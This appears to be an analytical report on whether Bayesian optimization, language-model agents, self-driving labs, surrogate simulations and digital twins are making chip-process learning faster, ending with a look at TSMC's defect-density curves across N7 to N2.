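Six process engineers with PhDs played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They relied on what they knew about plasmas and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes. All improved quickly at first and then slowed down, because they struggled to meet all six targets at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best of them finished after spending $105,000, which would pay for 84 recipes at the engineers' average of four recipes per batch.

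### How Bayesian optimization chooses a recipe

The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, a method that picks each experiment from a statistical model of the results so far. It works like this:

1. Run some starting recipes. Lam's algorithms began with 32, spread across the whole range of settings.
2. Give each result a score for its distance from the target.
3. Fit a model that predicts the score of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
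4. Run the recipe that offers the best combination of a good prediction and high uncertainty.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the model and repeat until a recipe meets the target.

One rule for step 4 is to pick the recipe with the lowest value of

predicted distance − κ × uncertainty

where κ determines how much the algorithm values exploration. Suppose κ = 2. Recipe A resembles several that worked fairly well, so the model predicts a distance of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, for a value of 8. Recipe B lies in a region nobody has tried. Its predicted distance is 14 and its uncertainty is 5, for a value of 4, so the algorithm runs B. If B turns out badly, the model becomes more certain that recipes like it are poor, and the algorithm will probably run A next.

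Lam tested three versions with different statistical models. None had any training in physics or information about it, such as what oxygen does in a plasma, beyond the results of their own experiments.

### Engineer first, algorithm last

Working alone, the algorithms met the target at a lower cost than the best engineer in only 13 of 300 runs. Eleven of those 13 runs used the version with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that suits small datasets. Lam stopped all but one of the other runs when they reached $105,000. The one it allowed to continue met the target at $739,000.

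Pricing contributed to this result because the algorithms submitted one recipe per batch, so each recipe cost $2,000, compared with about $1,250 for the engineers. But the algorithms' main problem was that they spent most of their budget in regions an engineer would have ruled out.

Kanarik and colleagues therefore had the best engineer start the search, then gave an algorithm the engineer's results and a narrower range for each setting. The narrower ranges alone raised a random recipe's chance of success to 0.27%, about 90 times what it had been. They tried five handover points. At the earliest, the algorithms beat the engineer's cost in only 20% to 43% of runs. All three algorithms did best at the third point, where the Gaussian process version had a median cost of $52,000, just under half of what the engineer had spent alone. The cost rose again with later handovers.

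On the left side of the V, more data from the engineer helps the algorithm make better predictions. On the right side, the engineer is already fine-tuning, and each extra recipe costs money but gives the algorithm little new information. Changing one or two settings at a time is a slow way to satisfy six targets at this stage, and the algorithms changed many at once.

The halving probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. Kanarik and colleagues identified the best handover point only after trying all five, and they say that finding it in advance is an unsolved problem. They also compared the median of 100 runs with a single attempt by one engineer, although the V shape appeared with other engineers too. The simulator also left out most of the variation between real wafers, tools and measurements. That variation could do the most damage during fine-tuning, where improvements are small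 and the algorithms had their advantage.

#### Would the saving grow?

If algorithms halved the cost of developing each recipe, a fab could run twice as many useful experiments for the same money. That would be a one-off gain, worth at most one extra doubling of output.

However, the experiment also gives a reason to think the saving could grow. The algorithms did best close to tight targets, and Kanarik and colleagues expect the right side of the V might disappear if the targets were looser. Each new generation of chips tends to have tighter tolerances, so algorithms might save a larger share of the cost each time. The published game had only one set of targets, but Lam could check this by running it again with tolerances half as wide, and then a quarter as wide. If the engineers' costs rose faster than the algorithms' costs, the saving would grow as the targets tightened.

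In a later study, Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, met the same six targets after only five rounds on a simulated machine. They compare this with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. Their count leaves out the data used beforehand to train a neural network to imitate the machine. They also took the two comparison figures from Lam's study instead of running all the methods on one simulator. The approach could still reduce the total number of experiments if one trained network served many different targets, because the fab would have to collect the training data only once.

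### Agents that already know some chemistry

Kanarik and colleagues suggested that algorithms with built-in domain knowledge could take over from the engineer earlier. Language models have some of that knowledge from their training. Several of the studies below tested language models on tasks similar to Lam's game, though none used the game itself.

The simplest job was atomic layer deposition, which builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time. The tool releases a gas that reacts with the surface until no reactive spots are left, clears the chamber and then does the same with a second gas. Doses that are too short miss part of the surface, while overly long ones waste gas and time. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) asked agents built on two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, to find the shortest doses that would cover the surface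 in a simulated reactor.

The agents usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human experts use. An earlier machine-learning method needed nearly ten times as many, but it also had to choose how long to clear the chamber after each gas. Giving the agents background knowledge clearly reduced the number of experiments. On one process, an agent without hints needed 21 on average, while one told that the first gas had a low vapour pressure needed 13.

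The agents were less reliable than these averages suggest. When GPT-5 started from very short doses on the slowest process, its final doses produced only 86% of the full growth on average. In one set of ten runs, three ended with doses the agent had never tested. Yanguas-Gil also gave the agents a process in which the film never stops growing, so no dose is long enough. They recognised this in only 14 of 30 runs. For fully automated tuning of ordinary processes, Yanguas-Gil found no significant advantage over simple rules or conventional machine learning.

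More experiments don't always make up for missing knowledge. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) gave agents invented chemicals in another simulated reactor. The agents worked out the chemistry in all three attempts when the reactions were fast, but in none of three when one reaction was slow. Doubling their experimental time didn't help. When the researchers told them roughly how much a single layer should weigh, one of three attempts fully succeeded. In another, the agent found a different kind of growth and mislabelled it, and the third failed as before.

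The review *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reports that nine models averaged 0.96 out of 1 when turning a direct instruction into commands for a deposition tool. They averaged 0.82 when they had to work out which chemicals would produce a given film, and did worse on processes that appear less often in the literature. This is a problem for new chip processes, because little is publicly known about them. The best model scored 0.96 even on the harder task, so newer models may close the gap for published chemistry. However, a chipmaker's most valuable recipes are trade secrets, so an agent would have to learn them from the company's own records.

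### An agent on a real deposition tool

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, tested an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude models and worked from a laboratory's records. Its task was to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick. The deposition tool uses a plasma to knock atoms off a block of material, and the thickness of a layer depends on how long a shutter stays open. A separate language-model session extracted the deposition rates from the records, and the agent then wrote recipes in the tool's language.

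The layer pairs in the first two mirrors were about 20% too thick, mainly because carbon was arriving 30% faster than the records indicated. Using measurements of both mirrors, the agent calculated new shutter times from

time = thickness ÷ rate + 6.07 seconds

where the extra seconds allow for a delay before material starts to build up. Each carbon layer had to be 5.38 nm thick and the new rate was 0.0552 nm per second, so the shutter had to stay open for about 103.6 seconds instead of 133.4. The next mirror was off by 2.26%, within the 3% limit that Penkov and colleagues had set in advance. After a second correction, the error was 0.79%. Further corrections would have achieved little, because identical recipes had earlier produced thicknesses that differed by 1.7%.

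Using the language model cost $42.28, but people did much of the remaining work. They measured the mirrors, entered the results and amended the agent's instructions seven times. They also loaded the samples, except once, when the operator forgot and the agent ran the whole recipe on an empty holder. It had no sensor that could have detected the mistake. The agent also left the ruthenium base layer at about 13 nm instead of 19.7 nm, even though the measurements showed the error. (Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, which the paper discloses.)

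A technician could have made the correction with a calculator. The carbon layers in the first mirrors were about 7.0 nm thick, so scaling the shutter time in proportion would have given about 102 seconds, almost the same as the agent's answer. Penkov and colleagues had planned to compare the agent with a person using the same software, but never made the mirror needed for the comparison. The study shows that an agent can write and correct recipes on real equipment, which could save engineers a lot of time, but it provides no evidence that the agent needs fewer depositions than a person would.

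### An agent that writes new rules

Bayesian optimization can only adjust the settings that someone gives it, but some recipes grow as engineers work on them. In lithography, light blurs the pattern projected onto the wafer, so chipmakers distort the pattern on the mask to compensate. The recipe for these distortions can contain thousands of lines of rules for particular shapes. When an engineer adds a rule to fix the worst spot, another spot becomes the worst, and the new rule may interfere with old ones.

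*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that edits a recipe, runs it through a commercial lithography simulator, and uses its notes on what each edit did to choose the next one. The agent had ten trials on each of 20 small layouts. On average, the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nm on the layer that forms the transistors' gates, and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm on the first layer of metal wiring.

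These tests did not involve wafers. Bayesian optimization barely helped, with errors of 17.9 nm on the gates and 21.8 nm on the wiring, but it could not write local rules. The best of the other language-model agents, which could write them, reached 16.5 and 17.8 nm. VPEvolve was far ahead of both on the gates but only modestly ahead on the wiring. Some of its advantage came from remembering earlier trials. Without that memory, its errors were 8.1 and 16.1 nm.

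The intermediate results show how the errors fell as the agent ran more trials:

| Layer | Error at the start of the period | Error at the end | Fall per doubling of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, trials 1 to 10 (median) | 8.4 nm | 5.2 nm | 13% |
| Wiring, trials 5 to 10 (median) | 18.5 nm | 15.3 nm | 17% |
| Wiring, trials 57 to 100 (one layout) | 12.5 nm | 10.9 nm | 15% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. The rates are similar across doublings, as on an ordinary learning curve. With a constant chance of success, later doublings would have brought much larger cuts than earlier ones. On the gates, the first trial more than halved the error, which looks like a one-off gain, and improvement then continued at a familiar rate. Three pairs of points are weak evidence, though, especially since the longest run used a different language model, and the table shows printing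 error rather than cost.

Each run also began with an empty set of notes, so the results don't show whether lessons from one layout would help with the next. Such carryover could matter more than the slope within a run. If each recipe an agent developed reduced the trials it needed for later ones, learning per unit would keep growing with experience, and the curve could become steeper.

### Self-driving laboratories

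Outside chip manufacturing, there is more evidence from self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies of them. Their main measure of speed is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by a reference method ÷ experiments needed by the algorithm

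The median was 6, but results varied widely. In one simulated campaign to improve palladium films, the algorithm needed 100 steps to match what random sampling achieved in 10,000.

The acceleration factor tended to rise with the number of settings. A steeper learning curve would need savings that grow with the difficulty of the problem, but much of the growth here comes from the comparison with random sampling, the most common reference method, which becomes impractical as settings are added. Suppose a good recipe needs every setting to be in the right tenth of its range. Random sampling would then take about 100 tries with two settings and 10,000 with four. An algorithm that needed 15 tries per setting would take 30 and 60, so its acceleration factor would rise from about 3 to 167.

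Engineers don't choose recipes at random. Lam's best engineer used about 84 recipes where random sampling would have needed about 33,000, an acceleration factor of roughly 400. That factor is very approximate because it rests on about one success among the 35,000 random recipes that Lam tried (0.003%). The learning rate depends on whether algorithms' advantage over engineers grows as problems get harder, which a comparison with random sampling can't show.

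Adesiji and colleagues also compared the best result after a fixed number of experiments. The algorithms' lead over the reference method was largest after 10 to 20 experiments per setting. Before that, the algorithm has too little data to choose well, and afterwards the slower method starts to catch up. Lam's 11 settings would require 110 to 220 experiments to reach that range, or $220,000 to $440,000 at the algorithms' cost of $2,000 per experiment. This may be another reason the algorithms did so badly alone on a budget of $105,000.

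#### Thirty thousand cheap experiments

A laboratory can also speed up learning by making experiments very cheap. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences. In that project, GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of living cells.

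Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that ingredient costs fell from the previous record of $698 per gram of protein to $422. Roughly half of this 40% reduction came from making the mixture about 23% cheaper per litre, and the rest came from producing 27% more protein per litre. The work took six months and 480 plates of tiny samples. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures, although their figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008. R&D World reports 36,000 experiments.

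It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because staff also made changes of their own. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the way they prepared the cell extract. They then gave the model internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Results improved sharply in the next round. Extract and DNA accounted for about $242 of the $276 saving, so the staff's improvements could have contributed a good deal. Staff also changed the stock solutions after GPT-5 pointed out that supposedly identical samples differed by more than 40%. Typical variation then fell to 17%, which would cut the number of repeats needed to detect a given difference by about four-fifths.

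Performance in small tests did not reliably predict performance in larger containers. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the one that was cheapest in test tubes produced the least protein in the plates the laboratory used for its main search. Even the test tubes held only 20 microlitres, so a factory would have to check the recipe again at full scale.

The $422 covers only ingredients, not the robots, computing or experiments. If the whole campaign had cost, say, $1 million, a producer would have to make about 3.6 kg of the protein to recover the money. This approach would be far more expensive for fabs. At Lam's price of $1,000 per recipe, 29,527 trials would cost almost $30 million before batch charges. To learn this way, a chipmaker would need either much cheaper physical tests or simulations good enough to replace them.

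### From one recipe to a whole process

Each chip study dealt with a single step or layer, while an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps. Cutting the cost of every recipe by a given percentage cuts the total by the same percentage. If 400 recipes each cost $105,000 to develop, the total is $42 million, and halving the cost of each reduces it to $21 million.

A chip can fail even when every step meets its specification. For example, a hole at the narrow end of its permitted range might be harmless unless a later step deposits a film at the thick end of its range. Engineers may not discover such combinations until the wafers are finished, which can take months. A recipe algorithm that aims only at the original specification could therefore meet it and still produce a bad chip.

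Standard Bayesian optimization treats the whole experiment as a fixed procedure with one final result, so it doesn't use measurements taken along the way. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) extends it to use them. In a fab, such an algorithm could choose an etching recipe based on measurements of the film, or stop processing a wafer that was already unlikely to work.

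Recipe algorithms could make the learning curve steeper if they could quickly retune every step that a change affects, because this would weaken the interactions that slow progress in the search models. Kanarik and colleagues expect algorithms to have their greatest advantage over engineers when a process only needs retuning, for example when a fab transfers it to another tool.

A direct test would have engineers and algorithms develop recipes for chains of two, four and eight interacting process steps, on real tools or in a digital twin, with targets set only for the finished structure. If the engineers' cost-to-target rose much faster than the algorithms' as the chain grew longer, the saving from using algorithms would be growing with the difficulty of the problem.

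## Replacing physical trials with simulation and automated design

If engineers could calculate a trial's result accurately enough, they would not need to process a wafer to see it. In *AI Destroys the Old Learning Curve* (2025), an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal, Rosenthal and Zuckerman argue that AI lets a company gain experience before production by running millions of simulations. They write that experience then grows "almost instantly at no real cost", and that the learning curve collapses rather than just steepening.

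The examples are decisions about capacity, warehouse space, delivery routes and risk. Someone who simulates a warehouse already knows most of the rules, such as how much fits on a shelf and how long a truck takes to arrive, whereas engineers in a chip fab are often still trying to find out what the rules are.

### What engineers can simulate

| Simulation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Plasma | Gas, electric charge and energy inside an etching or deposition tool |
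| Feature profile | The shape that the tool cuts or coats on the wafer |
| Process flow | The 3D structure that many steps leave behind |
| Lithography | The pattern that a mask will print |
| Factory logistics | Queues, tool use and the movement of wafers |

Flash memory chips, which store data in phones, need narrow holes through a tall stack of films. In *Review of virtual wafer process modeling and metrology for advanced technology development*, Hargrove, Wen and colleagues (2023) simulated etching such a hole through 32 layers, about 1,000 nm deep in total. They ran 180 virtual trials, varying how much the hole tapered, how far the etch spread sideways and how differently it etched the two materials in the stack.

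The hole reached the bottom only if its walls were steeper than 88° in every layer. Walls that lean 2° from vertical close in by about 35 nm on each side over the hole's depth, so a hole less than 70 nm wide at the top would close before reaching the bottom. More sideways etching solved the problem but made the top of the hole too wide.

Engineers would have to wait weeks or months for real wafers and then cut them open to learn this. Hargrove and colleagues, who work for a Lam subsidiary that sells the simulation software, say a virtual study typically takes days.

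### How a fast model replaces a slow one

Detailed physics simulations can be too slow for a wide search. A surrogate is a machine-learning model that imitates a slower simulation. Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Plasma II*, compared six surrogates for the plasma between two electrodes, the arrangement in many etching tools. Several of the team work at a Huawei research centre. They proceeded like this:

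1. Choose combinations of gas pressure, voltage, frequency and electrode gap that cover the useful range.
2. Run the slow simulation for each combination, which took 5.32 processor-hours on average.
3. Train a neural network to predict the plasma throughout the chamber from the four settings.
4. Test the network on simulated cases that were not in its training data.

Simulating ten values of each setting in every combination would mean 10,000 runs, or 53,200 processor-hours. The two best surrogates reached an average error of 2% after 100 training runs, or 532 processor-hours, and could then predict the rest cheaply. (An engineer who only wanted to compare 50 combinations would do better to run the slow simulation.)

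A surrogate model can have a low average error and still make large errors where accuracy matters most. The surrogate that needed the least data still required 1,000 training runs to predict the density of ions near the wafer to within 5%. Yang and colleagues then used knowledge of the physics to reduce this to 100 runs, by giving more weight in training to regions where positive and negative charges separate, as they do near the wafer.

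SK hynix has built a surrogate model that predicts the etched shape. According to NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations*, the model represents the structure as connected points and moves them in small time steps. Each point's movement depends on its neighbours, so the model can learn local rules from relatively few examples. NVIDIA, which sells the processors and software for this work, says surrogates can reduce simulation times from hours to milliseconds. It lists the changes that made SK hynix's model more accurate but gives no error rate.

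### Calibrating the model with wafers

A surrogate trained only on simulations will reproduce their errors. Engineers therefore calibrate the simulation by adjusting its uncertain quantities until its results match measurements of real wafers.

Suppose a simulation uses an etch rate of 2 nm per second and predicts a hole 120 nm deep after 60 seconds, but the holes in the test wafers are 108 nm deep. Lowering the rate to 1.8 nm per second makes the simulation match, and it now predicts a depth of 240 nm after 133 seconds. But the etch may start at 2 nm per second and slow steadily with depth, because less gas reaches the bottom. That would also give 108 nm after 60 seconds, but only about 212 nm after 133.

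Both versions of the model fit the test wafers perfectly, and engineers could distinguish them only with a deeper test hole. Calibration therefore has to cover the range in which engineers will use the model, but a new generation of chips usually takes them outside the range already calibrated.

A team leader at SK hynix described this difficulty at a conference in November 2026. Each year's new products bring new equipment and materials, which leaves much less time than in other industries to make a model accurate, as 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*. Experimental data are scarce during development, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly because a real etching process has at least five stages. SK hynix therefore trains a surrogate on a small amount of data and uses it to generate more. This helps engineers explore more recipes, but the generated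 data can't correct errors in the simulation that the surrogate imitates.

### Faster computing at TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix

Most published figures from chipmakers describe faster computing, and many come from NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that its software had made chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the same announcement that the technology was strengthening the company's manufacturing, but gave no figures.

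The gain was much smaller in computational lithography, which repeatedly calculates how to distort a mask to offset the blurring of light. NVIDIA says TSMC improved either cost-effectiveness or time by 20–50% for the same cost of ownership. *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속* (이, 2026) reports that NVIDIA and Siemens announced in October that they had made these calculations up to 12 times faster. The TSMC figure is probably a better guide to the saving, because it accounts for the cost of the processors and is not a best case. Chipmakers already computed their masks, so most of the benefit is cheaper calculation rather than fewer wafers.

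A Samsung researcher said that simulating heat and deformation across a chip used to take about a day and now takes between tens of seconds and a minute, a gain of 1,000 to nearly 4,000 times, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*. EconoTimes' *Samsung speeds up chip simulation in collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) reports an example from NVIDIA in which the time fell from 18 hours to 41 seconds. AI was only part of the reason, because the faster calculation also used a coarser grid and ran on graphics processors instead of a conventional 32-core processor.

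For a similar analysis, SK hynix's team leader reported a gain of more than 30 times from dividing the calculation among graphics processors. The company's June 2026 announcement of its partnership with NVIDIA includes no performance figures.

#### Speed and accuracy

Faster simulation lets engineers compare more recipes, but prediction errors limit the benefit. Suppose the true quality of possible recipes follows a bell curve. Engineers simulate some of them and build the one with the best predicted result. The table shows how much better than average that recipe really is, in standard deviations of true quality.

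| Recipes simulated | Perfect simulator | Simulator whose errors are as large as the real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The perfect simulator finds a better recipe among 100 candidates than the inaccurate one finds among 1,000. With 10,000 candidates, the inaccurate simulator predicts an advantage of about 5.4 standard deviations for its top recipe, twice the real advantage, because a recipe is more likely to rank first if the simulator overrates it. Millions of simulations are therefore much less useful than millions of physical trials, unless the simulator is extremely accurate.

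Simulated trials aren't free. Samsung plans to use more than 50,000 NVIDIA processors in its AI factory project, which covers chips, mobile devices and robots. At an assumed $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost more than $1.5 billion.

### Finding yield problems before production

The most dramatic simulated result comes from Lam's digital twin (a simulation calibrated with real-world data) of a complete process for making gate-all-around transistors. In this advanced design, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins* describes how engineers defined more than ten kinds of failure, such as neighbouring structures touching. They varied the process settings around a baseline and counted the failures. A machine-learning program then chose new targets for the measurements a fab takes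 during production.

One kind of short circuit fell from about 80% of cases to almost none, and another from 69% to 4%. The overall pass rate rose from 1.6% to 87.2%. If this happened on real wafers at the same cost per wafer, each working device would cost 98% less.

However, the article reports no wafers made with the new targets. The baseline was also so poor that it left a lot of room for improvement, and a fab already selling chips from a process would have fixed most of these problems. Once the pass rate has reached 87.2%, eliminating every remaining failure would reduce the cost by only another 13%. Lam could repeat the exercise for the next process, but the gain for this one is one-off.

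In Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* (2026), Hargrove and colleagues use a virtual DRAM process to show how the same approach can work for memory chips. Their software measured the area where each capacitor's contact meets the transistor below, flagged places where it was too small, and looked for settings that would keep the most chips within specification. They built the model from public information about DRAM, so it demonstrates the method rather than a gain at a particular fab.

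There is less evidence from real wafers, but it is more relevant to the learning rate. Silicon Semiconductor's *Fabtex Yield Optimizer improves processes for high-volume Manufacturing* reports how an unnamed chipmaker used Lam's commercial software on a persistent defect caused by an interaction between steps ranging from the start to the middle of the process. The software identified the most important steps and recommended a correction, which worked on real wafers without causing other systematic defects.

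Interactions like this slow improvement in the search models, so software that regularly resolved them could make the learning curve steeper. A single success isn't enough to show that it does, and the announcement omits both the rise in yield and how long the engineers would have needed without the software.

### Designing products that are easier to make

Engineers can also change the product to suit the process. In the earlier film-thickness example, redesigning the chip to tolerate an error of 3 nm instead of 2 nm would cut failures from 4.6% to 0.27%. This is a bigger improvement than reducing the variation in thickness by 29%, and the fab would not have to change its tools.

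Automated layout can also make a chip smaller. Under the Poisson yield model, shrinking a 4 cm² chip by 10% raises its yield from 13.5% to 16.5% at a defect density of 0.5 per cm². About 11% more chips also fit on the wafer, so each working chip costs 26% less. At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², the same shrink saves only 14%. A more compact layout therefore saves the most when the process is immature and defects are common, provided the tighter pattern doesn't cause new defects.

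Simulation can inform even larger choices, such as which manufacturing process to use. Hargrove and colleagues compared three ways of making the metal wiring in a chip, including how process variation would affect each as the wires got closer together. A company could use such a comparison to reject a process before buying the equipment.

Public cases with a measured effect on cost or yield are hard to find. In the closest case, also from Silicon Semiconductor, a chipmaker used virtual processing to correct systematic defects in a new product as its design went to the fab. Without the correction, the defects would have affected every wafer and stayed hidden until the final electrical test. The chipmaker saved "months", but the announcement gives no figures for cost or yield. Samsung (2026) describes a strategy of using AI agents to optimise design, engineering and manufacturing together.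 If the strategy worked, it would make corrections like this routine.

Designers of assembled products such as robots can also reduce the number of parts, which leaves fewer joints that could be defective. If a product has 100 joints and each has a 99.9% chance of being sound, about 90% of the products will have no defective joints. With 50 joints, about 95% will have none.

Fewer parts do not necessarily mean fewer interactions, though. If a designer replaces ten brackets with one casting, assembly immediately becomes cheaper. But a flaw anywhere in the casting ruins all ten brackets, and improving one bracket means changing the mould that shapes the other nine. The product could start out cheaper and then improve more slowly. To raise the learning rate, automated design would have to make the slowest-improving components easier to change independently, which is a different goal from minimising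 the number of parts.

### What still needs real wafers

A digital twin can predict only the failures included in its model. Suppose 87.2% of devices made with Lam's optimised process avoided the known failures, as simulated, but an unknown mechanism independently caused 20% of devices to fail. The true pass rate would be about 70%, and more runs of the same simulation would not reveal why.

New structures make unexpected problems more likely. Chakarov (2025) warns that mechanical failures may become more common as manufacturers move to 3D memory and logic, including flash chips with more than 1,000 layers. Engineers can add mechanical stress to a simulation, but only once they suspect that it matters and have measured how the materials behave.

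Reliability also takes time to check. A chip can work when it leaves the fab and fail a year later. To find such failures sooner, manufacturers run sample chips at high temperature and voltage, commonly for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Simulation can predict known kinds of wear, but the test is also meant to catch unknown ones. Running the chips hotter would shorten the test but could cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

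### How much faster a fab could learn

As with fault diagnosis, the time a wafer spends in the fab limits what faster analysis can achieve. Suppose one learning cycle takes 30 days of analysis and 60 days of processing. If AI removed a share f of the total time, the number of cycles per year would rise by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f)

Removing all the analysis makes f one-third, so the fab gets 1.5 times as many cycles.

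| Change | Days per cycle | Cycles per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4.1 | – |
| Analysis ten times faster | 63 | 5.8 | 1.43 times |
| Instant analysis | 60 | 6.1 | 1.5 times |
| Instant analysis and 20 days less waiting in the fab | 40 | 9.1 | 2.25 times |

Making the analysis ten times faster achieves most of the possible gain, and making it a further thousand times faster adds almost nothing. Even at its original 18 hours, the simulation that Samsung cut to 41 seconds would take up less than 1% of a 90-day cycle. If all the fab's learning came from these cycles and its learning rate was 20%, running 1.5 times as many would make its chips 12% cheaper at any given output, a useful saving but far from a collapse of the learning curve.

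#### Less waiting

The last row of the table assumes that AI also shortens the processing. Wafers spend much of their time in the fab waiting for tools, and in the simplest model of a queue

average wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the tool is busy. At 90% use, a wafer waits nine times as long as the step itself takes. At 80%, it waits four times as long. The model assumes that wafers arrive at random, so better scheduling can reduce the wait without leaving the tool idle more often.

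Simulations of factory logistics could help with this. Applied Materials, which makes chip equipment, uses digital twins of whole fabs to plan tool placement and find bottlenecks. SK hynix is developing similar twins. TSMC is exploring a virtual fab for comparing tool layouts, and NVIDIA reports "notable" productivity gains from faster scheduling at TSMC, without giving a number. Logistics simulation is also the use closest to the examples in the Wall Street Journal piece. But better scheduling doesn't shorten the time wafers have to spend in the tools.

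#### More learning from each cycle

Instant analysis would let engineers run at most 1.5 times as many cycles in a given period, but they could also learn more from each cycle. Suppose a new process normally takes 12 cycles of 90 days, or 1,080 days, to reach its target. If simulation ruled out most of the bad ideas in advance, four cycles might be enough. If instant analysis also cut each cycle to 60 days, development would take 240 days, making it 4.5 times as fast. Better predictions would account for a factor of three and faster analysis for a factor of 1.5.

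Engineers can also try several ideas at once. If each trial has a 20% chance of success, testing one idea per cycle takes five cycles on average to find one that works. Ten independent trials in the same cycle have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. AI could help by suggesting enough different ideas and analysing all the results. But the ten trials use more wafers, and engineers can't use the first result to choose the second trial, so parallel trials increase learning per year much more than learning per unit.

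Short test flows avoid most of the 60 days by running only the steps needed to answer a particular question. Analysis can then take up most of the cycle. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, a set of slides by Osowiecki, Kanarik and colleagues, indicates that electron microscopy and image processing take roughly 13 to 144 hours in each etching or deposition trial. It also gives Lam's own figure that real-time measurement could make the cycle 100 times shorter.

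Suppose a trial of only part of the process takes one day to prepare and run and three days to measure. If measurement were instant, engineers could run four times as many of these trials in the same period, compared with 1.5 times as many trials of the full process. They would still need full runs to check for problems in later steps.

Counting those full runs would be a good way to tell whether simulation is making the curve steeper. If each new process used to need 12 runs and now needs four, the fab has made a one-off gain. If the next process needs three and the one after that needs two, learning per unit is still growing. That growth could not last long, because even a perfectly designed process needs one full run to prove it works.

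## Checking whether chip yields now improve faster

If AI tools are raising the learning rate, each new process should reach a given defect density after fewer wafers than the last one needed, once we adjust for newer processes usually being harder. Chipmakers have the records to check this but rarely publish them. They occasionally release a curve of defects over time, the yield of a test chip or a remark by an executive. On this evidence, new processes are improving about as fast as older ones did, perhaps somewhat faster, but there is no evidence that AI caused the difference.

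### TSMC's defect curves

TSMC calls its recent processes N7, N5, N3 and N2, after sizes in nanometres that no longer match any real dimension on the chip. It has compared their defect densities at its own conferences for years. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reports that N7 had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began. N5 had 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, early in its production, and TSMC expected the density to fall below 0.10 the next quarter. According to TSMC, N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same stage.

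N5 had an advantage unrelated to learning. It relied more on extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns, so one step could replace four older ones. If every step adds equally to defect density, new equipment that removes a tenth of the steps lowers it by a tenth, even if the engineers have learned nothing.

TSMC showed a longer comparison in April 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes. Its horizontal axis is time, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. N5 had the fastest early fall in defects, and N7 improved more gradually. N2 started with more defects than N5 but then fell sharply, on roughly the same path as N3. N2 was still two quarters away from mass production, so only the beginning of its curve existed. (Tom's Hardware printed a version of the chart that ChatGPT had redrawn, which is not a good place to read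 off exact values.)

The fastest early improvement came from N5, which went into production in 2020. If AI had been steadily raising the learning rate, the newest processes should have the steepest curves. But N2 was TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors, which are harder to make. Better tools could have offset that difficulty without making the curve steeper, so the chart can't rule out a benefit from AI.

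#### More wafers and more designs

By 2026, TSMC was more positive about N2. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) reports an "improved yield learning curve" despite the added complexity. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reports that a TSMC executive said N2's yield was ahead of N3's at the same point. Neither report gives a figure.

TSMC also has more wafers to learn from with N2 than it did with N3. It is starting N2 production in five fab phases (sections of a site that run much like separate factories) within a single year, and Nenni puts N2's projected first-year output at 45% above N3's. If defect density fell by 20% with each doubling of output, the extra wafers alone would leave N2 with 11% fewer defects than N3 at the same age. The gap would have to be larger than that to show that TSMC had learned more from each N2 wafer than from each N3 wafer.

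N2 also has more varied customers. It had four times as many tape-outs, or finished designs sent to the fab, as TSMC's 3 nm process had at the same stage, according to *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026). Different designs stress a process in different ways, so they expose faults that a single product might not. In a 2025 slide, TSMC named production volume and product diversity as the main reasons defects fall faster.

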